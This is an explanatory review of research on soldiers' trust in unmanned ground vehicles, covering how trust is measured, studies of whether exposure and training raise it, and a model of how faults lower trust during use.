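# Soldiers' trust in unmanned ground vehicles: what exposure changes, and how far trust extends to ambiguous combat

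## Unmanned ground vehicles, and how trust in them is measured

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle or robot with no person aboard. UGVs range from suitcase-sized tracked robots to machines built on the chassis of an armoured vehicle. Armies use them to dispose of bombs, carry supplies, bring back the wounded, scout and shoot. The war in Ukraine has made their use widespread.

Nearly all unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are meant to go where a soldier would otherwise have to be. This works only if soldiers let the machine do the job. Military researchers therefore want to know whether soldiers trust UGVs and whether that trust grows with exposure, meaning any contact from a briefing to use in war. They also want to know whether trust holds in an ambiguous situation, where the available information can be read in more than one way as to who is present, what they intend or what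 the rules allow.

Measuring soldiers' trust in a robot is harder than it looks. Suppose a squad leader sends a small robot into a building and its camera shows empty rooms, but the squad leader still sends a soldier in to check. Later, on a questionnaire, the squad leader rates their trust in the robot six out of seven. A researcher would report high trust from the questionnaire alone, but not from the decision to send in a soldier.

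### Types of vehicle

The most familiar job for UGVs is bomb disposal, in which a specialist uses a small robot to inspect a suspect object from a distance. Marine Corps bomb-disposal teams lent robots of this kind for the experiment with infantrymen that Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020) describe in *This is my robot*. US Army engineers have begun to try larger vehicles for mine clearing. In October 2025, the 36th Engineer Brigade paired a driverless vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield, according to *RACER's finish line* (2026) from DARPA, the US military's research agency. RACER was DARPA's programme for off-road driving software that works on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors.

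One current supply vehicle is the ULTRA, an off-road model from the Seattle company Overland AI that carries up to 1,000 pounds at up to 35 miles per hour. *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply* (Army Times) describes trials in which it resupplied mortar units. In June 2026 Overland won a $20 million Marine Corps production contract for "about a dozen" autonomous vehicles. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) calls the contract the first of its kind.

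The same machines often evacuate casualties. When the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment assessed several companies' UGVs, one test was to deliver supplies to soldiers and then carry a casualty out, as the military's media service DVIDS reports in *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech*. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle in November 2025. DARPA's programme manager said robots could take over trips of 12 or 15 km into enemy territory that human scouts now make.

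The most recent example is an armed one, a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 in which four vehicles searched for targets. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle climbed a hill using satellite imagery, spotted a possible target and stopped. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target roughly 300 yards away. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

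### Who is in control

UGVs also differ in how much a person does. In teleoperation, a person steers continuously, as with most bomb-disposal robots. In supervised autonomy, the vehicle performs a task itself while a person watches and can intervene. At Fort Knox, one operator oversaw all four vehicles this way. In full autonomy, the vehicle performs the task unsupervised. The RACER vehicles in the November 2025 exercise came close to full autonomy, at least in their driving, since soldiers gave them a reconnaissance task and the software chose the path.

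The level of control can differ between functions of the same vehicle. The Fort Knox machines drove and searched on their own, but a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement" (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, 2026). A soldier may reasonably trust such a vehicle to cross a field but not to tell a fighter from a civilian.

In late 2026, the best of these vehicles drive off-road without GPS or a pre-mapped route. According to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, the ULTRA's sensors detect changes in terrain, and the vehicle alters course to find a clear path. Some vehicles also find possible targets and stop to wait for instructions. DARPA says its software can adapt to new terrain after a day of retraining, while earlier systems needed weeks. Driving on ordinary roads still takes some preparation. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army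 is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that people will spend the first few weeks driving the cars around Fort Benning to build the maps.

Much of this information comes from the agency that paid for the software and the company that sells it. DARPA's account describes successful demonstrations but gives no failure rates, which a soldier would need to judge how far to trust the vehicle. DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to collect soldiers' feedback, according to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

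### Trust, intention and reliance

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of how people use automation. For them, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Both conditions matter because a squad leader who already knows that the building is empty doesn't need to trust the robot, and neither does one who loses nothing if the robot is wrong.

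Lee and See place trust in the middle of a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. People often call several of these "trust", so it helps to compare them.

| Term | Meaning | In the squad leader's case |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | A general readiness to trust machines, whatever the machine | Whatever the squad leader felt about machines before seeing this one |
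| Trust | The attitude that this machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable | What the six out of seven is supposed to express |
| Intention to use | A stated willingness to use the machine | "I would send it in first next time" |
| Reliance | Letting the machine do the task, or acting on what it reports | Partial: the robot went in, but so did a soldier |

Trust is not the only thing that determines whether someone uses a machine. Lee and See mention workload, operators' confidence in their own ability, too little time to engage the automation, and effort that outweighs the benefit. The squad leader might have orders to have a soldier check every room, or might trust the robot highly but trust the soldier even more. Sending the soldier therefore doesn't prove that the questionnaire answer was false.

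Propensity to trust is a trait of the person, and it matters most at the start. Lee and See report from research on trust between people that general expectations matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. If the same holds for robots, soldiers with little experience of a UGV would rely on their general view of machines when the situation is unclear. Trusting people are not necessarily careless, though. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when the system's reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

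### Calibration

Whether more trust is good depends on the machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in a given situation. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

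Suppose the squad leader's robot finds nearly everyone in a bare room but misses half of the people who hide behind furniture. A squad leader who sends a soldier to check only the furnished rooms has well-calibrated trust. Sending one into every room would be undertrust in the bare rooms, and sending nobody would be overtrust in the furnished ones. Lee and See call this matching of trust to particular functions and moments "specificity", and a single score for trust in the robot cannot measure it. Judging whether the squad leader's trust is well calibrated also requires knowing the robot's error rate in each kind of room.

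### The machine or its operator

The agent in Lee and See's definition can be a machine or a person, and with a UGV it is often both. If an operator two streets away is steering the robot, the squad leader depends on the operator's skill and attention as well as on the camera and radio link. Someone who agrees that "the system is reliable" may be thinking of any of these.

Yurkovich and colleagues told 40 infantry Marines that a small UGV could scout a courtyard and a building autonomously. A researcher was actually steering it out of sight, a common technique that psychologists call "Wizard of Oz". Half of the Marines first "trained" the robot in a video game, and the hidden driver then imitated their style of play. The other half were told that a leading Silicon Valley firm had written the code. The Marines were therefore reporting their trust in an autonomous system that did not exist,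 based on how a person drove the robot. This method can show how soldiers respond to a robot they believe to be autonomous, but it is much less useful for finding out how they respond to the mistakes that real autonomous software makes.

### Questionnaires

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. The most popular is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", and people rate each from 1 to 7. Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements, then average all twelve.

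*Trust in Automation* (2025), in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, includes expert comments that the scale's developers tested single words but published whole statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the form itself skews ratings upwards, so some of the squad leader's six out of seven may come from the form. This bias matters a good deal when someone takes an average above the midpoint as proof that soldiers trust a robot, but less when a study compares two groups on the same version, because both groups' scores should rise.

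Some evidence supports the scale. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran two studies of the full scale, each with 270 people in the United States who read short descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car. In the study that varied performance, people who read about a well-performing system scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who read about a poor one. Trust scores also predicted intention to use the system better than anything else the researchers measured, including propensity to trust machines. Propensity to trust other people mostly had no detectable relationship with trust in the AI. But the participants were civilians reading text on a screen, and the researchers acknowledge that stated intentions can differ from behaviour. They also produced a three-statement version of the scale, short enough to repeat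 during a task.

Some researchers don't use the scale as published. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation. Kohn and colleagues (2021) complain that newcomers write their own questions and never validate them.

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report on a US Army programme that collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live firing with an armed four-legged robot. They argue that general questionnaires miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, and that developers validated those questionnaires mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. They therefore wrote their own questionnaire, which let soldiers compare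 the AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding firing on their own side.

A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, sorted the questionnaire into four groups. Three made some sense: whether the device follows the mission plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran opposite to the expected direction. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly blamed confusing questions. A validated questionnaire for soldiers with armed robots would be very useful, but this one had not yet been validated.

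A questionnaire remains the most direct way to learn what the squad leader thinks, and it is inexpensive. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists the main drawbacks. People may give the answers they think the researcher wants, and they tend to report more trust in an imagined situation than they would act on when the risk is real. In most studies, people also answer only once, at the end, so the results miss how trust rose and fell.

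### Choices and glances

Trust can also be measured by watching what people do. Before the robot set off, Yurkovich and colleagues let each Marine choose between driving it by remote control and letting it run autonomously. While the robot worked, the Marine counted blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for the other demands on a squad leader's attention. Eye-tracking glasses recorded each look at the robot's video, on the reasoning that a person who trusts the robot checks on it less often. Afterwards the Marines filled in the Jian scale, with its statements in random order.

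Of the 19 Marines who had trained their robot, 12 chose autonomy, against 9 of the 21 who had the off-the-shelf version. But average trust scores on the questionnaire were slightly lower for the trained robot, at 4.79 against 4.96. Glances were almost equal, at about 37 per Marine in each group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and bad weather had cut the experiment short, so they are weak evidence of which robot the Marines trusted more. Still, a researcher who used only one of the three measures could have formed a different impression depending on which one it was.

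Each behaviour also has explanations other than trust. A Marine may choose remote control because driving is more interesting, or because a squad leader is responsible for what happens. The Marines chose before they had seen the robot work, so their choice could reflect a general tendency to trust machines as much as trust in that robot. Those who picked remote control then heard that it had a fault, and the researchers suspect that this lowered their later ratings.

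A Marine might look away from the robot's video because the counting was hard, or look at it often because it was useful, whatever their trust in the robot. The glance measurements also varied so much that, in the group that trained its robot, the standard deviation was as large as the average. The researchers had to exclude anyone who looked only at the video or only at the counting task. This made sense statistically, but those Marines may well have been the ones who trusted the robot least and most.

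Observing behaviour avoids the problem of people describing themselves too generously, but Rezaei Khavas points out that the researcher then has to decide which behaviour counts as trust. A film of our squad leader would show incomplete reliance but not the reason for it. In the Marines' experiment, too, nobody was at risk. Yurkovich and colleagues recommend that a repeat make participants more vulnerable, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability.

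### Implicit tests

Implicit tests are meant to measure attitudes that people don't report, or perhaps don't know they have. In a 2025 experiment, 113 undergraduates with an average age of 18.7 sorted pictures and words as fast as they could. The pictures showed two remotely piloted robots that the US Army uses for reconnaissance, a tracked UGV and the dog-like Spot, and the words were positive or negative. In some rounds, participants used one response for Spot and positive words and another for the tracked UGV and negative words, and in other rounds the pairing was reversed. Sorting faster when Spot is paired with positive words counts as an implicit preference for Spot.

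The students took 877 milliseconds on average when Spot was on the positive side and 939 when the tracked UGV was. The difference was statistically reliable but modest (about a third of a standard deviation). The students had also filled in two questionnaires, one on negative attitudes to robots and one on how much power they were comfortable with robots having. Scores on neither questionnaire correlated with the test results (r = −.09 and r = .05).

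There was little reason to expect a strong correlation between the students' questionnaire answers and their test scores, because both questionnaires dealt with robots in general, while the test compared two particular robots. Someone can dislike all robots and still prefer the one that looks like a dog. The lack of a strong correlation therefore need not mean that the students' answers concealed a hidden view. The researchers suggest that the students knew too little about battlefield robots to give meaningful answers, and that the preference for Spot may reflect a liking for dogs. In the earlier work on service robots from which they adapted the test, scores did correlate with what people said and intended.

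A test like this can detect a first reaction to a robot's appearance, and it would be harder to fake than a questionnaire. It does not measure trust in Lee and See's sense, because nothing was uncertain and the students had nothing to lose. No soldiers took part, and nobody used a robot. The experiment did not test whether a quicker response to a picture of Spot would make a squad leader any less likely to send a soldier in after the robot.

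## Whether contact and training raise trust

*Beyond the Code* (2025), a magazine article from Seton Hall University's Buccino Leadership Institute, advises leaders who want soldiers to trust robots to offer low-risk training and repeated exposure. The article contains no new data, and it calls the extent of soldiers' trust in robots unclear. Its advice raises two separate questions. One is whether soldiers who have already encountered a robot trust robots more than soldiers who haven't. The other is whether giving soldiers contact with robots raises their trust.

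Comparing soldiers who have used UGVs with those who haven't can give a different answer from measuring the same soldiers before and after exposure. If a battalion asks for volunteers to try out a new UGV, it will probably get the soldiers who like machines. If they score higher than their comrades on a trust questionnaire a month later, the trial may not be the reason. Conversely, a bomb-disposal specialist who has spent years watching robots get stuck may trust them less than a recruit does, even if every training course raised the specialist's trust a little at the time.

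### Officers who had already met a robot

Estonia is a good place to study the effect of earlier contact with UGVs, because the Estonian company Milrem Robotics has worked on them with the country's defence forces since 2017, and an infantry platoon used one of its vehicles in Mali in 2019 and 2020. For *Tehnoloogia kasutamise kavatsust mõjutavate faktorite analüüs*, Saremat (2021) sent an online questionnaire in 2020 to all 702 officers and cadets of the land forces, the general staff and the military academy, and 344 replied.

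Of those 344, 86 (25%) had encountered a UGV and another 89 had encountered some other unmanned system. Of these 175 people, 171 rated the experience as positive. Saremat worked for Milrem, a manufacturer, but the main result on earlier contact is not one a manufacturer would be likely to want.

Saremat measured intention to use UGVs and general propensity to trust technology, not trust in a particular vehicle, so the survey is only indirect evidence on whether earlier contact raises trust. It was based on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to predict whether people would take up computer programs.

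The model predicts a person's intention to use a system, and through it their actual use, from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the person's expectation that the system would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is the expectation that using it would take little effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness. Everything else, including earlier training, is an "external variable" that affects intention by changing these beliefs. In this model, driving a UGV around a training area makes an officer keener to use one only if the officer comes away thinking it is more useful or easier to handle.

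The officers rated statements such as "I think UGVs are useful" and "I think learning to use a UGV would be easy" from 1 to 7. Saremat added questions about risk and about trust in technology, then ran a regression, a method that estimates how much each factor adds to a prediction when the others stay constant. Four factors helped to predict intention:

| Factor | Standardised weight |
|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | .36 |
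| Age | .22 |
| Propensity to trust technology | .15 |
| Perceived ease of use | .14 |

A weight of .36 means that an officer one standard deviation above average on perceived usefulness, and otherwise average, would state an intention .36 standard deviations above average. Older officers were keener than younger ones, the opposite of what several studies of self-driving cars have found. The four factors together accounted for about 30% of the variation in intention. Earlier use of unmanned systems did not improve the prediction, and neither did rank or experience of missions abroad, which half of the respondents had.

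The regression can't show that contact makes no difference, because it holds perceived usefulness constant. Suppose that meeting a UGV convinces officers that it is useful, and that this makes them keener to use it. The regression would miss this effect, because it compares officers with and without contact who think the UGV equally useful. If contact raised perceived usefulness by half a standard deviation, intention would rise by about .18 (half of .36), but the regression could still give contact a weight of zero. Detecting such an effect would require comparing how useful and how easy to use the two groups of officers thought UGVs were, and Saremat does not report that comparison.

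Some civilian evidence suggests that contact can make robots seem easier to use. In *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations*, a study of robots that show people around, those with earlier robot experience felt more capable of dealing with one. Interviews suggested that experience had taught them things such as how close the robot would come and what to do when an exchange went wrong. Some people who rated their own ability highly still worried about abrupt movements or unreliable navigation. Even if soldiers learn from contact in the same way, greater ease of use would change their intention to use the vehicles only a little, because ease had a much smaller weight than usefulness in the Estonian results.

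The weight of .15 understates how much general attitudes to technology mattered. Saremat also fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once and allows for error in the questionnaire. In this model, propensity to trust technology had a direct link of .13 to intention. It also had links of .34 to usefulness and .35 to ease, which in turn had links of .47 and .18 to intention. Multiplying along each path gives .34 × .47 ≈ .16 and .35 × .18 ≈ .06, so the indirect routes add up to about .22. Officers who trusted technology in general tended to see UGVs as more useful and easier to use, and this accounts for most of the link between their propensity to trust and their intentions.

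Contact may do little to change soldiers' general trust in machines. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), an experiment with civilians in autonomous vehicles, average propensity to trust was 3.24 before the drives and 3.37 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If soldiers are similar, a week with a UGV would affect their opinion of that UGV but barely change their general trust in machines.

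The Estonian survey was also poorly suited to detecting effects of contact. The analysis grouped officers who had glimpsed a robot at an exercise with officers who had operated one for months. Because nearly everyone rated their contact as positive, Saremat could not compare good experiences with bad ones. Before answering, all respondents read a description of a UGV that can follow a set route by itself, run for at least 12 hours and navigate without satellites. Reading this was itself a form of exposure, and may have narrowed the gap between officers who had encountered a UGV and officers who hadn't.

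Saremat's intention scale began with six military functions, but Saremat dropped supply, command and protection because the answers on them did not fit with the rest. The final score therefore covers only firepower, reconnaissance and manoeuvre, and leaves out carrying supplies, which Saremat describes as the main job of UGVs at the time. Saremat also dropped a question on whether UGVs might be unreliable, which did not fit the risk scale, possibly because respondents had nothing to compare a UGV's reliability with. Contact ought to help with that judgement, and Saremat suggests asking again once UGVs are in wider use.

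### A machine gun in another room

In *Teaming with a Robot*, Ortiz, Fiorella and colleagues (2010) measured 144 US soldiers' trust before and after contact with a robot. Half were novices, averaging 4.3 months in the army, and the other half averaged 28.3 months. They worked in teams of four, a machine gunner and three riflemen, and fired modified weapons at targets on a projection screen.

Each team fought through a desert scene and an urban scene twice. The first time, the gunner was beside the riflemen with an ordinary machine gun. The second time, the gunner sat in a separate room and used a camera to aim the gun, which stood in front of the screen on a mount that could turn and tilt. The soldiers filled in a questionnaire about trust in unmanned systems at the start and again after each version of the urban scene.

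| Average trust score | At the start | After the manned version | After the remote version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (72) | 20.64 | 21.03 | 21.50 |
| Experienced soldiers (72) | 18.75 | 18.26 | 18.38 |

Novices' trust rose by 0.86 points from start to finish, a statistically significant change (p = .031). Chance alone would produce a change this large about three times in a hundred. Experienced soldiers' trust fell by 0.37 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .282). Ortiz and colleagues conclude that exposure and practice improve trust among soldiers new to unmanned systems.

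A standardised effect gives a better idea of size. It is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which here equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of soldiers. This gives an increase of 2.20 / √72 ≈ 0.26 for the novices and a decrease of 1.08 / √72 ≈ 0.13 for the experienced soldiers. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. An effect of 0.26 also implies that the change varied widely among novices. If their changes followed a bell curve, about four in ten ended the day with no more trust than they started with.

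The paper doesn't directly test whether the two groups responded differently, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't prove that they did. In a rough test using the published figures, the two changes are 1.23 points apart, or about 2.4 standard errors, so the groups probably did differ. But this calculation, like the original tests, treats every soldier as a separate case. The four members of a team shared one gunner and one good or bad run, and there were only 18 teams in each group. Allowing for this would make both the novices' rise and the difference between the groups less certain.

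The order of events is a bigger problem, because every team did the manned version first. The novices had gained 0.39 of their 0.86 points by the end of that version, when only the gunners, a quarter of the soldiers, had practised with the remote weapon. The experienced soldiers' score fell only during this stage and rose slightly after they had worked with the weapon. So something besides teamwork with an unmanned system was changing the scores, possibly growing familiarity with the simulator or the questionnaire.

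Scores for the quality of teamwork rose in both groups too, and Ortiz and colleagues accept that the teams may just have become more comfortable with each other. Having half of the teams start with the remote weapon would have helped to separate these explanations, as would a control group that did the manned version twice and answered the same questions at the same points. Without either, we can't tell how much of the 0.26 change over the afternoon was due to the remote weapon.

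The experienced soldiers' trust started almost two points below the novices', or about half a standard deviation. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that it did not change because these soldiers might already have used unmanned systems and formed a view. If so, the soldiers with more contact had less trust. But the paper doesn't report how many had used such systems, and the two groups came from different bases. The researchers also gave the experienced teams targets that appeared more briefly and were harder to see, which may have made the weapon look less capable.

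The gun that the soldiers learned to trust was also quite different from a UGV, since it did not drive and did nothing without the gunner. One question was about confidence in the operator's ability to "obey commands and follow instructions", so part of the score measured trust in a nearby colleague. That is reasonable for a teleoperated weapon, but it makes the result a poor guide to trust in vehicles that choose their own route. The researchers also wrote the questionnaire themselves, and they acknowledge that its validity is uncertain.

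### Marines who trained their robot

Ten years later, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School tried a more ambitious kind of training in the Marine experiment described in the previous section. All 40 Marines drove a virtual copy of the UGV in a video game before a hidden researcher drove the real one. One group believed the game was teaching the robot how to behave, while the other used it only to learn what the robot could and couldn't do.

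Yurkovich and colleagues had two reasons to expect that the group that trained its robot would trust it more. People tend to value things more when they helped make them, which psychologists call the "IKEA effect". And in an earlier experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder, people who shaped a piece of software by repeatedly choosing the version they preferred trusted the result more. That experiment took place on a screen, and the Marine trial was meant to find out whether such trust carries over to a physical robot in front of a real building.

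The Marines who trained their robot spent about 28% longer in the game on the same tasks. But they were not significantly more likely to choose autonomy, and average trust was about 4.9 out of seven in both groups.

With only 40 Marines, the trial could have missed a useful effect. The published figures are compatible with training having lowered trust by as much as about 0.7 points or raised it by as much as about 0.3. (The paper labels the spread of the trust scores as standard deviations, but its *t* statistic makes sense only if they are standard errors.) A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 points, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations. That is more than three times the effect among the novices with the remote weapon.

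The trial tested whether one kind of contact builds more trust than another. It couldn't show whether training raises trust, because every Marine got a session in the game, leaving no untrained group, and nobody measured trust beforehand. Both groups could have finished at about 4.9 whether they started at an average of 4.0 and the game raised their trust, or started at 5.8 and the robot disappointed them. Including more Marines would have made the comparison between the groups more precise, but it wouldn't have solved this problem.

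The Marines who had chosen autonomy later gave an average trust rating of 5.04, against 4.69 for those who had chosen remote control, but the difference was not significant. If it was real, either the Marines who wanted remote control had trusted the robot less all along, or they lost trust when they heard that the remote control was broken. A questionnaire at the start could have distinguished these explanations. Yurkovich and colleagues considered one, but worried that it would reveal the experiment's purpose and so bias the Marines' answers. This is a real drawback of measuring trust twice, though a control group that fills in the same questionnaire would at least show how large the bias is.

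At the end of the trial, regardless of the robot's state, a researcher also asked each Marine whether to send a fire team across the courtyard and into the building, a decision close to what a squad leader does in combat. The session finished once the Marine agreed, and the paper does not compare how readily the two groups did so.

The official account of the trial was more optimistic than the paper. In *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming*, Chagoya (2020) quotes Christian Fitzpatrick, a researcher on the trial and co-author of the paper, as concluding that if Marines take part in development from the start, "they would trust the unmanned capability to a greater extent". But the paper reports "no indications or trends on trust". The trial is therefore not evidence for Fitzpatrick's conclusion, though he may well be right.

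### Cadets in a simulator and in the woods

The headline of the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) could give the same impression. The article describes a study in which cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point helped to crew a simulated armed UGV. One cadet controlled its movement and another its weapon, while Ralph Brewer, an army computer scientist and retired master sergeant, acted as vehicle commander. The simulator ran the real vehicle's autonomy software on a gunnery task, so the cadets, unlike the soldiers with the remote weapon and the Marines, dealt with the software's actual behaviour.

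The researchers wanted to find good measures of trust and cohesion for crews of this kind, so they recorded the cadets' voices, heart rates, skin conductance, questionnaire answers and gunnery scores. According to Brewer, the cadets learned the basics "with minimal training time", which is encouraging for ease of use. But the article gives no trust scores and doesn't compare trust before and after, so it leaves open whether the cadets' trust grew. It does show that the army was working out how to measure trust in an armed UGV.

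A study of West Point cadets on summer field training is more informative, even without numerical results. Segars and Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that 357 cadets took part in exercises with Spot, a dog-like robot. About three in four had never used a robot in military training. Researchers introduced Spot in a couple of minutes and let the cadets choose whether to use it. The cadets gave Spot spoken orders, and a researcher operated it by remote control to carry them out.

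Some cadet platoons had a robot available for a raid on a group of buildings during an exercise. They first reacted with eye-rolling, and several left the robot behind or kept it as a backup. Others sent it ahead to scout the objective, then to climb stairs and check rooms. Once, it went through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Trust grew slowly among the cadets who used the robot, and most did not trust it enough to use it until near the end of the exercise.

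Other platoons had to hike through thick woods to attack an enemy vehicle. Some of these cadets started out enthusiastic, and one compared the robot to the Terminator. But the robot was too slow to keep up, and so noisy that they feared it would give them away. Their trust faded, and they abandoned the robot.

The two groups had the same robot and the same short introduction, but contact moved their trust in opposite directions. A model that Yurkovich and colleagues borrow from Sheridan could explain this. In it, a user predicts what a machine will do, watches it, and revises the prediction if it was wrong. Contact would then raise trust when the robot does better than a cadet expected and lower it when the robot does worse. The average change across a mixed group of cadets could therefore be near zero even if nearly all of them had changed their minds.

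Because the cadets chose whether to use Spot, the platoons that came to trust it may have been more open-minded to begin with. Segars and Rovira also don't report trust scores, so the size of the changes is unknown. And part of what the cadets learned may have been about the robot's operator. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024) reports that, in military exercises with the same model of robot, people who trusted the operator more also trusted the robot more, relied on it more and were more willing to use it again. This is a correlation, and a robot that performs well could just as easily lead people to trust its operator.

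### Measuring the same people repeatedly

Contact can have a much larger effect on trust than Ortiz and colleagues found. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 drivers rated their trust in an automated car before and after driving one in real traffic for the first time. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, an effect of 1.13 standard deviations, which is more than four times the remote weapon's effect on novices. Average mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03.

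The drivers were civilians, and their situation differed from the soldiers' in ways that probably matter. They sat inside the machine, so they were at risk if it failed. The car was also a finished model already on sale, doing the job it was built for, whereas the gun was a laboratory prototype. A soldier who watches a UGV cross a field from a safe distance gets weaker evidence than a driver whose car has just merged onto a motorway. But the car was not under fire, and a good drive in traffic may be a better guide to the next drive than a good exercise is to combat.

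Even careful measurements before and after contact can mislead if trust rises and falls in between. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a better design, in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot in a laboratory and completed the same 14-question trust scale at five points. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. If the researchers had measured trust only at the start and end, their conclusion about contact would have depended on how well the robot's last few minutes went. Participants also completed a questionnaire on their general attitude to robots before meeting this one, which makes it possible to allow for differences between people.

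Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of soldiers with UGVs in 2025 or 2026. The longest exposure in recent military research was to a humanoid robot, in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 62 US cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot that helped with tasks such as checking targets and 21 with a human in the same role. Afterwards the cadets faced a moral dilemma, and the robot or human adviser recommended an answer. Almost equal shares changed their minds, 49% with the robot and 48% with the human.

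That result is striking after months of shared work, and it is closer to a measure of reliance than a questionnaire is. But Tossell and colleagues set out to measure how much the advice influenced cadets after three months, and they had no comparison group that met the robot for the first time on the day. Cadets might have followed an unfamiliar robot's advice just as often. The robot also gave its advice beside a mission display, so it couldn't fail in the ways a moving vehicle can, such as getting stuck in a ditch.

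Long training with real armed vehicles has had less encouraging results. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports low to moderate trust among crews in a field trial, even after substantial training. Soldiers in Ukraine have had far more contact with UGVs than anyone in these experiments, but there is no control group to show how that contact affected their trust.

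A convincing study of training would measure soldiers' trust first, then randomly assign their units either to train with a UGV immediately or to wait. Both groups would answer the same questions on the same days. Any change in the waiting group would show the effect of the questionnaire and ordinary army life, and the additional change in the trained group would be the effect of the training. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations of the change in trust, the study would need about 230 soldiers in each group, and more if whole squads trained together. It would also have to record how often the vehicle failed and at which tasks, since higher trust is an improvement only if the vehicle is reliable enough to justify it.

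## How faults, explanations and repairs change trust during use

A soldier who spends a week with a UGV finds out how often it gets stuck, loses its radio link or stops for no obvious reason. If the vehicle does worse than the soldier expected, the soldier will justifiably trust it less. The West Point cadets who took a slow, noisy robot into the woods, for example, had good reason to trust it less by the end.

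Exposure might also lower trust in a vehicle that usually works. People seem to react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes, so a few faults can outweigh many uneventful trips. The size of this effect depends on how much more strongly people react to failures and on how often the vehicle fails.

### A rule for updating trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a rule for how trust changes as a person watches a robot succeed or fail. It uses two running totals, *a* for evidence that the robot works and *b* for evidence that it doesn't. Trust is the favourable share of the evidence:

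trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Every success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and every failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting totals represent what the person believed before seeing the robot do anything. (Strictly, trust in this model is a beta distribution, a probability curve that covers the values from 0 to 1, and *a* / (*a* + *b*) is its average.)

In an invented example, a soldier's totals for a supply vehicle start at 8 for *a* and 2 for *b*. A successful trip adds 1 to *a*, and a failed trip adds 5 to *b*. The failure weight may be somewhat high, since Guo and Yang illustrate their rule with a failure weight only two and a half times the success weight.

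| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 18 | 7 | 0.72 |
| 45 further successes | 63 | 7 | 0.90 |

Ten good trips raise trust by 0.10, and then one bad trip lowers it by 0.18. At three trips a day, the vehicle would have to run for 15 days without a fault before trust returned to 0.90.

The size of the totals matters as well as their ratio. If the soldier had started with totals of 80 and 20, trust would again have been 0.80, but a failure on the first trip would have lowered it only to 0.76. With totals of 8 and 2, the same failure would have lowered it to 0.53. A fault on the first day of training can therefore lower trust much more than an identical fault a year later.

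In the long run, the starting totals hardly matter. If the vehicle completes 90% of its trips, every ten trips add 9 to *a* and 5 to *b* on average, so trust moves towards 9/14, or 0.64. A soldier who began at 0.80 would end up trusting the vehicle less. For trust to settle at 0.90, the vehicle could fail only once in 46 trips. If the soldier gave successes and failures equal weight, trust in the original vehicle, with its 90% success rate, would settle at 0.90.

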